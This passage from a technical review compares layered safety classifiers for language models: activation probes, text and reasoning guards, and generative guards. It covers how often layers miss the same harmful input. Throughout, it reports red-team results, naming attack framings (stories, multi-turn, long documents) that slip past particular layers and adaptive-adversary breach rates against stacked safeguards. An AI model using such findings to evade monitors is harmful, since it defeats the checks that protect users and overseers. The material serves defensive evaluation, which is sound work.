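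The probe also used a different model, reading the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, while the text classifiers came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and a smaller internal model. Some of the benefit may therefore come from adding a larger model rather than from reading activations. A text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 would be a useful control, and the researchers had already trained one to label the probe's data.

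The probe learned to imitate a text classifier, so it may have inherited some of that classifier's mistakes, which would make its errors more like those of other text classifiers. But it learned from different labels than the text classifiers it was compared with, which could make their errors less alike. Training the probe on the original labels gave similar performance, but probes that perform similarly can still miss different inputs.

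They also chose each pair's mixing weight on the test set itself, by minimising the attack success rate. This search can give all the weight to the better classifier, so the average can't look worse than that classifier alone. This is probably a minor problem for the main result, because every pair had the same advantage and equal weights were nearly optimal for the probe and the small classifier.

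The choice of attacks could matter more. In the paper's earlier rounds, people attacked systems guarded by text classifiers. If the 7,000 exchanges came from similar rounds, the attackers were trying to evade text classifiers rather than a probe, which would favour the probe.

Finally, the probe depends on the model it protects. Its weights fit one model's activations, so a developer has to train a new probe for each new model. An attack that changes how the model represents a request can also affect the probe's input. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than the model's output, but the fixed set of 7,000 attacks can't test this. Adversarial prompts can defeat probes at two different depths of the same model.

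### What the production cascade adds

Hired attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version directly and found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. They had found five in 569,000 queries against an earlier cascade of two text classifiers. The newer cascade's rate is lower, but a result this good would occur about half the time even if the two were equally vulnerable. The cascades also protected different models.

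The reduction in compute is much clearer. The production system's classifiers used about an eighth of the compute that the earlier cascade's classifiers did. In tests on the 7,000 exchanges, a cascade of the probe and the small classifier could stop more attacks than the small classifier alone, with a hundredth of the compute.

But like any cascade, it uses only part of whatever independence the two views provide, because the text classifier never runs on attacks that the probe lets through.

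### Reusing the main model's layers

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had earlier compared two ways of using the protected model's computation to detect harm. One was a linear probe, and the other was a copy of the model's last layer, retrained to detect harm while the rest of the model stayed unchanged. They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons, and tested them on about 6,500 harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones.

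The retrained layer performed about as well as a separate classifier that needs a quarter of the main model's compute to run. The best probes' performance was between that of classifiers that need 2% and 9% of that compute. The retrained layer fitted the training data much worse than fully trained classifiers with similar test results. This suggests that it learned something different from them, but it may still miss the same attacks.

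Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then used these low-compute classifiers as the first stage of a cascade, with a fully fine-tuned version of the largest model as the second. The cascade was sometimes slightly better than the second stage alone, even though the first stage can only remove flags. They think the two stages make uncorrelated errors, so the first removes many of the second's false alarms and few of its correct flags.

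The researchers didn't measure the correlation, and the explanation mainly concerns false alarms, so the two stages could still miss exactly the same attacks. They also warn that probes might do worse under direct attack, because the attackers who wrote some of the test prompts had been targeting other systems.

### Gemini probes and prompted language models

At Google, Kramár and colleagues compared probes with text classifiers on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one of the text classifiers was the same model, prompted to judge the request. The probes were trained on the labelled examples, but the prompted model was not.

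How a probe combines the activations of different tokens greatly affected how many attacks it missed. A linear probe that averaged over the whole input missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long documents, because the harmless text outweighed the harmful part. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3% of those attacks, although it was trained only on short inputs.

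The table compares this probe with the prompted model.

| Type of attack | Missed by prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | Missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Hidden in long documents | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Spread over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% |

The probe is better on known jailbreaks and long documents, and the prompted model is better on conversations and stories. But both classifiers do worst on stories and second worst on conversations, so their performance is correlated across the types of attack.

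The difficulty model gives a rough estimate of this effect. If the five types are equally common and misses are independent within each type, the prompted model misses 11.5% of attacks overall and the probe misses 16.5%. The two miss the same attack 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.9% if their misses were fully independent, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.07. Some requests within a type are probably harder for both classifiers, which would raise φ further, but the published rates don't show by how much.

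Kramár and colleagues also combined the two in a cascade that sends about 8% of inputs to the prompted model. The cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone, but the error bars were wide and overlapping. The error measure also weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, so the improvement need not mean the two classifiers miss different attacks.

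## Training on different objectives

Two classifiers with the same architecture and input can learn different things if their training objectives differ. A developer can use a different loss for the same harmful-or-harmless label, model the data differently, or train a layer on a different question. One borderline example is the chemistry question "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and what gases do they give off?" Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, but a few might want to cause harm.

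### A different loss for the same label

Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to an example's correct label. If annotators marked 20% of a group of similar questions as harmful, a flexible classifier learns to give those questions a score of about 0.2.

A cost-weighted loss counts mistakes on harmful examples more heavily. If each harmful example counts w times, the best score changes from p to

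wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 10, the score for the cleaning question rises from 0.2 to 0.71, so a layer with a threshold of 0.5 flags it. But the formula raises every score without changing the order. If both classifiers fit the data well, one is redundant in a veto stack, just as one of two thresholds on the same score would be. Weighting can change the order only when a classifier is too simple to fit all the data, because the weights then affect which examples it gets right.

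A contrastive loss trains the classifier's internal representation to place examples with the same label close together and examples with different labels far apart. The cleaning question's score then depends on whether it ends up near questions about household accidents or near requests for poisons. This could change the order of the scores, although the labels still determine which examples belong together.

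Changing the loss seems to have a modest effect. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) compared image networks trained with different losses and found similar representations through most of the network, with consistent differences only in the last third. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same text encoder as a safety classifier with each of three losses. Its average F1 score was 82.9 with cross-entropy, 82.9 with label smoothing and 81.8 with a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. Those scores don't show whether the three versions miss the same inputs.

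### The study of 82 image models

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured how errors differ between training methods. They collected 82 models that classify ImageNet photographs and compared them with an ordinary ResNet-50. Fifty-one differed from it in hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), 17 in architecture, two in objective and 12 in training data. Most comparisons used only models with accuracies between 74% and 78%.

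The table shows some of the pairs. The last column gives the accuracy after averaging the two models' predictions. The share of images that both models got wrong and the error correlation φ are calculated from the published figures.

| Difference from the ResNet-50 | Second model | Exactly one right | Both wrong | φ | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 19.4% | 0.76 | 77.31% |
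| Hyperparameters | ResNet-50, strong label smoothing | 10.3% | 18.8% | 0.72 | 77.26% |
| Architecture (smallest difference) | MobileNet-V2 | 10.3% | 17.9% | 0.71 | 78.48% |
| Architecture (largest difference) | ViT-B/16 | 14.7% | 17.1% | 0.60 | 78.85% |
| Objective | SimCLR | 12.8% | 17.6% | 0.65 | 78.35% |
| Objective | DeiT-Tiny | 12.5% | 18.3% | 0.66 | 77.93% |
| Objective and data | ALIGN | 23.0% | 12.5% | 0.37 | 83.42% |

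Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that errors become less correlated as training methods diverge, with changes of seed having the least effect, followed by hyperparameters, architecture, objective and dataset. The evidence for where objectives rank is thin, because only two models were trained with different objectives. SimCLR first learns without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, and DeiT-Tiny learns partly from another model's predictions. The error correlations of both fall within the range of the models that differ only in architecture. The researchers also acknowledge that they changed the architecture along with the objective, so any differences in errors may not come from the objective.

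The study's best-known result is in the last row, where two models with accuracies of 76.5% and 75.5% reached 83.4% together. But one of them, ALIGN, was trained to match images with captions on a separate and much larger collection of images, an advantage that layers trained on a single labelled dataset can't have. The SimCLR row better indicates what those layers could gain. If two safety layers each miss 10% of harmful inputs, lowering φ from 0.76 to 0.65 would cut the share that both miss from 7.8% to 6.9%.

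Other results in the study also suggest that differences in training data make models differ. CLIP, another model trained on captioned images, did better on human-made objects, while the ResNet-50 did better on nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data explains this. They also combined the internal features of two models and counted how many they needed for 76% accuracy. On average, pairs with different seeds needed 2,304 features, pairs with different architectures needed 1,392, and pairs with different training data needed only 512.

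Weak models could still improve the accuracy of a stronger one. When a model with 82.9% accuracy was combined only with models that had at most 77.4%, the combined accuracy rose to as much as 86.7%. The most useful additions differed from the strong model in their loss or their data, and often in both.

### A different way of modelling the data

An ordinary safety classifier is discriminative, meaning that it learns the probability of harm given the text. A generative classifier instead learns how likely the text is among harmful inputs and among harmless ones. Its score is

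log P(text | harmful) − log P(text | harmless)

A discriminative classifier may flag the cleaning question because of the words "dangerous" and "gases", while a generative one also has to account for the rest of the wording. Suppose "gases" is four times as common in harmful requests, but "cleaning products" is eight times as common in harmless ones. If those are the only informative words and their effects are independent, the question is twice as likely among harmless requests, so the score is negative.

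With unlimited data, generative and discriminative classifiers would rank inputs identically, because Bayes' rule converts one set of probabilities into the other. They can differ only in the mistakes they make when data is limited or inputs are unfamiliar. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that a discriminative classifier can stop at any cue that separates the labels, while a generative one must eventually learn the other features too. In its experiments on images and text, generative classifiers scaled better on data unlike the training set.

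LLaDA-Guard, from *Safety Reconstructed*, is a generative guard model. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can restore them, first on the assumption that the text is harmful and then on the assumption that it is harmless. It then compares the two results.

LLaDA-Guard's developers also used the same weights to predict the label directly. The average F1 score on five datasets was about 0.79 with direct prediction and 0.83 with the generative score. Both methods used the same architecture and data, but the comparison favours the generative score because the developers had fine-tuned the weights to restore text. It also doesn't show whether the two scores miss different inputs. One reason to expect some difference is that LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best F1 score wherever the developers placed a harmful phrase among harmless filler, while several ordinary guards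 did much worse when the phrase came early in a long text.

A detector of unusual inputs learns what harmless text normally looks like and flags anything far from it. It would probably pass the cleaning question, which is ordinary, but flag the same question written in a cipher. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained such a detector only on harmless English text. They report leading results on 18 benchmarks and up to 40 times fewer false alarms than specialised safety models. The detector also worked in more than 14 languages.

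Such a detector could complement an ordinary classifier well, because strange wording that confuses the classifier would make the detector more likely to flag the input. However, the detector misses harm expressed in ordinary language. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that fluent writing gets an attack past a filter for unlikely text but doesn't help it past a classifier that judges meaning. The detector also trains without the examples labelled harmful, and consistently wrong labels would mislead it as well as the classifier.

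*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a compromise, a guard trained on labelled prompts with an extra loss that teaches it to recognise unusual ones. Plainly worded harmful prompts don't count as unusual, so the guard's ordinary classifier still has to catch them.

### Guards that write out their reasoning

For the cleaning question, a guard that gives its reasoning before its verdict might write that the user is asking what to avoid, so the request is harmless. Its training loss covers both the reasoning and the label. A label-only guard trains on the same examples with the reasoning removed.

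Na compared training with and without reasoning on the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model and the same 127,465 examples, with three seeds each. The average F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. On T5, a smaller model, reasoning lowered the score from 80.0 to 73.0.

Na argues that a reasoning guard's reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. When Na had the guard reason through each input several times and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed on only 5% of inputs. This shows the verdict is stable across different chains of reasoning, but a guard that doesn't reason could still give a different verdict.

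*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared verdicts with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless inputs. With reasoning, it corrected 705 of these errors and made 63 new ones. The remaining 390 errors occurred in both modes and made up 86% of the false alarms with reasoning. On harmless inputs, adding reasoning was much like raising the threshold for flagging. If harmful inputs follow the same pattern, a layer with reasoning would catch little that a layer without reasoning misses, but the paper doesn't report how far the misses overlap.

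One study found that reasoning usually improves a guard model's accuracy but makes it much less useful under a strict limit on false alarms. When allowed to flag only 1% of harmless inputs, a fine-tuned Llama guard caught 40.0% of harmful ones without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1, so some harmless inputs score as high as the clearest harmful ones. In one example, the model's estimated probability that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

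At those thresholds, the direct mode alone misses 60% of harmful inputs. Adding the reasoning mode in a veto stack would lower this to 52% if the two modes' misses were independent, and to 46% at best, if they never caught the same harmful input. The share of harmless inputs blocked could rise from 1% to as much as 2%.

Chegini and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of the two modes, mainly because this worked well for detecting false statements. Their safety results support the recommendation less strongly. The table shows the share of harmful inputs that general models caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, averaged over nine safety test sets.

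| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

Averaging improves on the better mode by at most 1.3 percentage points, and for two of the five models it does worse. It would probably help more if the two modes had very different blind spots, though a veto could behave differently.

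Using two reasoning guards may not help much either. *LongGuard* (2026) groups 15 guards by how they fail on long texts, and puts both GuardReasoner and Nemotron-Reasoning in the group that tends to overlook harmful content in the middle.

### A different question

A developer can also train the layers to answer different questions. For the cleaning question, the answers might be:

- **Is the request harmful?** Probably not, because most people who ask it want to stay safe.
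- **Which clause of the policy does it break?** Perhaps one on toxic gases, unless the policy makes an exception for household safety.
- **Would the answer help someone do harm?** Slightly, although the warning labels on the products give much of the same information.

Training layers on different objectives can lower the correlation between their errors because each layer detects something different. An attacker who presents a request as part of a novel may hide the harmful intent from a layer that classifies requests, but the reply still contains usable instructions. A layer that classifies replies by whether they would help someone do harm can then catch the attack.

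But a low correlation may also mean that the layers detect different kinds of harm. Suppose half of all harmful requests concern chemical weapons and half concern cyberattacks. A chemistry layer misses 10% of the chemical requests and 90% of the cyber ones, and a cyber layer does the reverse. Suppose also that their misses are independent within each kind. These specialist layers can be compared with two general layers that each miss 10% of both kinds.

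| Stack | Overall miss rate of each layer | φ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 50% | −0.64 | 9% |
| Two general layers | 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% |

The specialists look far more diverse, but they miss more than twice as much harm. Adding the cyber layer lowers the miss rate on chemical requests only from 10% to 9%, so effectively only one layer covers each kind of harm. A developer can detect this by measuring the joint miss rate for each kind of harm and comparing it with the better layer's miss rate on that kind.

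Classifiers trained on different questions provide redundancy only for harms that more than one of them should flag. A request for a working nerve-agent recipe shows harmful intent, breaks a clause and would produce a dangerous reply, so three layers could catch it. Only one layer may be able to catch an innocent-sounding question with a dangerous answer. Each question also adds its own false positives. A thriller writer may ask about poison in menacing terms and get a harmless answer, but if any layer can veto, a flag from the request layer would still block the exchange.

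Using several policies often divides the labour this way. *PSRT* (2025) describes a test in which a query counts as harmless only if it passes all four of a guard's policies. If each policy covers a different harm, that is a veto stack with one guard per harm. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a guard that judges text against whatever policy the developer supplies at run time. One such model could serve as several layers, but those layers would share weights and probably many blind spots.

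Layers can also end up performing the same task when the developer intended different ones. *Safety Reconstructed* tested this by pairing the same harmless reply with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and instructing guards to classify only the reply. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard, but by only 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and replies. A reply layer that relies on the prompt is likely to fail along with the prompt layer when an attacker makes the prompt look innocent.

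The training data can cause the same problem. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) examines a detector that learns from a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. In 14 of the 15 models tested, the model had refused at least 95% of the harmful training requests, even after the researchers added some it had answered. The detector can't learn to distinguish "this request is harmful" from "the model will refuse this request" if the two almost always coincide. To train layers on different questions, a developer needs enough examples where the answers differ.

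Some guards predict the consequences of an action instead of judging the action itself. *SafePred* (2026) does this for AI agents that operate computers. It labelled 90.6% of steps correctly, compared with 89.5% for the best guard that judged only the current step, but these accuracies don't determine φ.

A second layer can also learn to predict when the first is wrong, which is the objective closest to what a stack needs. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested this on datasets that the second model had not seen. With worked examples in the second model's prompt, accuracy was on average 15.8 percentage points higher than when always trusting the first-layer guard. The gain was 25.8 points for a relatively weak guard and 13.6 for a stronger one. These figures include both corrected misses and corrected false alarms, but a veto stack can use only the corrected misses.

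## Measuring independence in an assembled stack

Few experiments on classifier diversity measure how often two safety layers miss the same harmful input, and fewer test the layers together as a working stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed did both with seven safeguards around one language model. They found that the safeguards' failures were strongly correlated, but no more so than the results of repeated attacks on the same model without safeguards.

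### Seven safeguards around one model

The main experiment protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that is easy to push into harmful answers. The safeguards were:

- a filter that blocks improbable text
- a statistic that flags unusual tokens
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- a probe on a middle layer of Vicuna
- a probe on an early layer of Vicuna
- a prompt that primes Vicuna to refuse
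- an aggregator that has Vicuna answer several slightly altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority.

The priming prompt and the aggregator never block anything themselves. They only change how Vicuna responds.

An adaptive adversary, which adjusts its attack to the defence it faces, tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every attack three times with different random seeds and counted an answer as a breach if an automated grader judged it harmful.

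They measured three quantities that people often treat as one:

1. Whether the adversary succeeds on the same requests when it attacks each layer separately.
2. Whether two layers fail on the same prompt.
3. How often the adversary succeeds when it attacks the whole stack.

The formula for the joint miss rate assumes that both layers evaluate the same input, so it applies only to failures on the same prompt.

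### Do the same requests get past each layer?

Alotaibi and Ahmed correlated the breaches of each pair of layers across the 100 requests. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, which looks like strong evidence of shared blind spots.

They then calculated the same correlation between repeated attacks on Vicuna with no safeguards. The three pairs of runs gave 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620, because the adversary tends to succeed on the same requests each time. The most correlated pair of safeguards exceeded this average by only 0.026, less than the 0.094 range of the three baseline values, and no pair was distinguishable from repeated attacks on the undefended model.

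The six pairs that include the guard model had much lower correlations, from 0.014 to 0.110, but this isn't a sign of diversity. The adversary got past the guard model on 3% of attempts and past the improbable-text filter on 72%. With rates that far apart, φ can't exceed about 0.11, and this pair reaches that limit because nearly every request that got past the guard model also got past the filter.

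To find out how much of the correlation comes from some requests being easier to attack than others, Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted the model

log-odds of a breach = α_d + uᵢ

where α_d describes how weak layer d is and uᵢ how easily request i succeeds against any layer. The differences between requests accounted for 69% of the variance. In a separate calculation, they held constant how often each request succeeded against the undefended model. This lowered the average φ of the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty removed 71% of the association. The fitted model gives a somewhat higher share, 83%.

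These percentages help explain why the layers fail together, but a developer shouldn't subtract the effect of request difficulty when judging a stack. A request that gets past every layer does the same damage whether the layers share a flaw or the request is hard for any layer to stop.

The grader could also have introduced correlation, because it sometimes gave different verdicts on identical text. One of the researchers relabelled 618 responses, mostly those that were difficult for the grader. With those labels, the baseline fell to 0.594 and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it.

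### Do two layers fail on the same prompt?

Alotaibi and Ahmed next took the final prompts from the attacks on each of the seven layers and on the undefended model, 800 in total. They gave all 800 to every layer and to Vicuna without any safeguards.

Four layers let nearly everything through. The improbable-text filter and the early probe blocked none of the prompts, the token statistic blocked 7 and the middle probe blocked 30. The guard model blocked 786.

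The filter and the early probe had a φ of 1.000 only because neither blocked anything. Each also had a φ of 1.000 when compared with no safeguard. If they had blocked some attacks, a φ of 1.000 would normally mean that they share every blind spot.

A layer can also block many prompts without adding much protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests much more readily. The middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but almost all of those would have failed anyway, so the results with and without the probe had a correlation of 0.965.

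### What gets past the whole stack?

A developer who has tested each layer separately might predict that a request will get past the stack only if it got past every layer in those tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of direct attacks on the assembled stack. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Best layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
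| All seven layers | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Both probes | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Text filter and token statistic | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Token statistic and aggregator | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Together, the six layers let through 0.57, compared with the 0.47 predicted from measuring each layer separately. They still did better than the best single layer, but none of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The seven-layer stack provides little evidence either way, because the guard model alone stopped 97% of attempts.

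Chance in the attack may explain much of the gap between prediction and measurement, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between the layers. The undefended model was breached on 74% of attempts, and repeated runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula for the joint miss rate, two runs would both succeed on about 67% of requests. A developer who treated those two runs as two safeguards would therefore predict a breach rate of 67% for a stack that has no safeguards and an actual breach rate of 74%. The gap for the two probes is almost the same size.

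The prediction counts a request as stopped if any one of the separate attacks failed, even by chance. An adversary attacking the real stack won't necessarily run into a separate chance failure for each layer.

Direct attacks can also mislead if the adversary is weak. In an earlier version of the study, separate measurements predicted that 19% of requests would get past the six layers, but the adversary got none through. After Alotaibi and Ahmed revised the attack and recalibrated the safeguards, it succeeded on 57% of requests.

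The choice of adversary also changed which layers looked strong. A second adaptive adversary, with a thirtieth of the first's search budget, got past the guard model on 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the first. It was less successful than the first against every other layer.

The stack also refused far more harmless requests than expected. Tested individually, the layers refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. The priming prompt and the aggregator probably caused this, since they change what Vicuna generates and what the probes then read. A stack made only of classifiers that all run on the original input wouldn't have this problem, because it can't block a prompt that no layer flags alone.

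### What this implies for layers trained on the same data

Most of the seven safeguards share no training data, and some involve no training. The study therefore doesn't test whether a diversity penalty, a new architecture or any other same-data method makes errors more independent.

The nearest case is the two probes, which Alotaibi and Ahmed trained on one pool of data and attached to different depths of the same network. They were the most correlated pair, with a φ of 0.646. This fits the expectation that such similar classifiers miss the same inputs, but the correlation isn't distinguishably higher than the baseline of 0.620.

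Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. Neither probe blocked any of the prompts the adversary had prepared against it on Vicuna, so their correlation mainly reflects which requests Vicuna would answer. The early probe was also poor at detecting harm. It separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful requests from harmless ones, which suggests it had largely learned to recognise topics.

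For same-data methods, the study is mainly useful for its controls. Without the undefended model as a control, the probes' φ of 0.646 would look like proof that training on the same data produces the same errors.

### Seven monitors without an adversary

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found overlapping failures without any attacker. The experiment used 647 harmful requests, each written in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect versions but only 12 of the blunt ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version but answered a softer one.

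Karne tested four text guards, two probes and a detector based on average activations, each set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Of the 21 pairs, 15 missed requests together more often than independent layers would. The table shows how many of the 344 requests got through.

| Monitors | False-alarm rate | Requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor | 1% | 153 |
| Best pair, each at its own 1% threshold | 1.8% | 108 |
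| Best single monitor at a looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| All seven, sharing one budget | 1% | 184 |

The best pair seems to stop 45 more requests than the best single monitor, but loosening that monitor's threshold would stop 37 of those 45. When Karne held every stack to a total false-alarm rate of 1%, no veto pair beat the best monitor alone, and the seven-layer stack was worse.

The two probes resemble same-data methods more closely than most pairs in either study. Karne trained both on the same 3,000 labelled prompts. One uses only the last token of a request, while the other learns which tokens matter most. On the 340 indirect requests that Gemma answered, they missed about 79% and 78%. Even if the probes were so diverse that their misses overlapped as little as possible, 57% of the requests would get past both, whereas the best text guard alone missed 45%.

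Karne traces the shared misses to the monitors' tendency to treat blunt language as evidence of harm. Training one guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three versions cut its misses on similar held-out requests from 78% to 6%, at the same false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts. The training helped with this blind spot far more than adding monitors did, but it raised false alarms on harmless prompts containing alarming words from 0.4% to 9.4%.

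### A fair comparison of the methods

A comparison of same-data methods should use one labelled dataset, with a pair of classifiers trained by each method. The simplest pair would differ only in the seed, and each other pair would add one change, such as a penalty, a second architecture or a different view of the input. A pair trained on separate halves of the data would show what the same-data methods gain by avoiding the split. Every method should get the same amount of tuning.

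Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, provide a good model for the training step. For each of 15 language models, they trained probes and text classifiers on exactly the same examples, so that a probe couldn't do better only because it had better training data. They tested both on prompts that reworded the requests or framed them persuasively. Probes that read the activations at the end of a request detected harm about as well as classifiers that read a numerical summary of its text. But classifiers with similar detection rates may or may not miss the same prompts, so a comparison of diversity methods would also have to count the prompts that both miss.

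Training five classifiers by each method, each with a different seed, gives 10 pairs within a method and 25 between two methods. The average over these pairs estimates what a method usually achieves, and the spread shows how much the result depends on the seed. Too few runs can give a clear but false answer. On Llama-2, the first two attack runs on the undefended model gave a baseline correlation of 0.504, which no pair of safeguards exceeded. A third run lowered the average baseline to 0.304, and eight pairs then exceeded it.

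The developer should set the thresholds so that every complete stack blocks the same share of harmless traffic, say 1%. A developer who instead lets each layer block 1% can mistake the effect of a looser threshold for a benefit of diversity, as Karne's results show. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The developer should calculate φ on harmful inputs alone and publish it with each layer's miss rate and the number of joint misses. The developer should judge which method is better by the joint miss rate at the chosen false-alarm rate.

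The developer should also run a no-defence control by giving every harmful input to the protected model several times without safeguards and recording which ones it answers. Karne drew eight responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as answered if at least one complied. Misses matter most on the prompts the model answered, because it already refuses the others.

A formula from Mishra and colleagues shows why the control changes the result. If the model refuses a share r of harmful prompts, a monitor's advantage over the model's own refusals is

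(1 − r) × share caught among answered prompts − r × share missed among refused prompts

When the monitor works alongside the model, only the first term adds protection, because the model already refuses the prompts in the second. In their experiment, the model refused 32% of harmful prompts, and a monitor that reads the activations just before the reply caught 44% at the same false-alarm rate. If that monitor caught 80% of the refused prompts, for example, it would have to catch about 27% of the answered ones, which would raise the share of harmful prompts stopped by 18 percentage points. That gain is larger than the 12-point difference between the two detection rates, although using both would also add false alarms.

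The control depends on recognising refusals correctly. A search for standard phrases had counted refusals in unusual words as answers, and these miscounted replies accounted for part of the monitor's measured advantage.

**Harm types absent from training.** Before training, the developer should remove whole categories of harm from the dataset and keep them for testing. Removing individual examples isn't enough, because similar ones would remain. People using separate guidelines should label the test cases, because mistakes in the original guidelines could otherwise hide the classifiers' misses. The developer should report results on familiar and unfamiliar harms in separate tables, because a method could make errors more independent on one but not the other.

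Finally, adaptive adversaries should attack each complete stack, its best single layer and the undefended model, with the same budget for each. More than one kind of adversary is needed because the guard model performed so differently against two of them. The developer should also repeat the attacks several times and keep every model version fixed. Yang found that a provider had answered 50 of 112 batches of requests to one judge with a different version from the one requested. The substitutions were concentrated in one of the test collections, so they could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the type of harm.

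### How many harmful inputs the test needs

Good safety layers rarely fail, so it is hard to measure how often they miss the same input. If two layers each miss 2% of harmful inputs and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of those inputs, or one in 2,500.

If a test of n different inputs finds no joint misses, the highest joint miss rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

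(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives n ≈ 3/p, so bounding the joint miss rate at 0.0004 requires about 7,500 harmful inputs with no joint misses.

Ruling out a strong correlation takes far fewer inputs. In the next table, each layer again misses 2% of inputs. The last column gives the chance that two independent layers would have no joint misses and so pass the test.

| φ to rule out | Joint miss rate at that φ | Inputs needed | Chance that independent layers pass |
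|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | 1.22% | 245 | 91% |
| 0.3 or more | 0.63% | 476 | 83% |
| 0.1 or more | 0.24% | 1,268 | 60% |
| Anything above 0 | 0.04% | 7,488 | 5% |

A few hundred inputs can show that a pair is much better than two nearly identical classifiers. But even at a φ of 0.1, the layers miss the same input about six times as often as independent layers would.

The last row also shows that 7,500 inputs aren't enough in practice. Two independent layers would average three joint misses in a test of that size, so they would fail it 95% of the time. A more realistic aim is to show that the joint miss rate is below 0.0008, twice the independent rate. Independent layers would have about an 80% chance of passing that test with roughly 24,000 inputs.

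Comparing two methods can take even more inputs. If one produces a φ of 0.73 and the other 0.6, the joint miss rates are 1.47% and 1.22% when each classifier's individual miss rate is 2%. A developer would need about 32,000 inputs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with separate test sets. Testing both methods on the same inputs would reduce the number, because the comparison would then depend only on the inputs where the two pairs of classifiers give different results.

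Yang encountered this problem with the 560 harmful agent actions described earlier. The layer that matches text patterns and one of the language-model judges missed 7 of the same actions, close to the 8 expected from independent errors. Two judges missed 29 of the same actions, compared with an expected 6. The pattern layer's φ with each of the four judges was close to zero.

This is some of the best evidence that very different mechanisms can fail on different inputs, but Yang could not establish independence. The test required the odds ratio, another measure of association, to lie between one half and two. Three of the four pairs had too little data to pass even if their measured odds ratio had been exactly 1, the value for independence. A looser test required φ to be below 0.30 in absolute value. All four pairs passed, but so did a pair of judges whose errors were clearly related, so Yang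 rejected this looser test.

The pattern layer also missed 53% of harmful actions in an area its rules did not cover. Independent errors are of limited use there, because the layer still lets through about half of the harmful actions the judge misses.

Repeating an attack on the same request adds less information than testing a new request. On Llama-2, the seven-layer stack of Alotaibi and Ahmed stopped all 300 attempts, three at each of 100 requests. With no breach in 100 requests, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3%. It would be about 1% if the attempts had been 300 unrelated requests. Paraphrases of one harmful request also add less information than new requests.

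Most of the work is collecting and labelling the harmful inputs. Once the first layer has classified 7,500 of them, the second needs to classify only the 150 or so that the first missed. The developer could look for more misses by attacking the first layer, but the result would describe inputs chosen to defeat that layer, so the bound would no longer apply to ordinary harmful requests.
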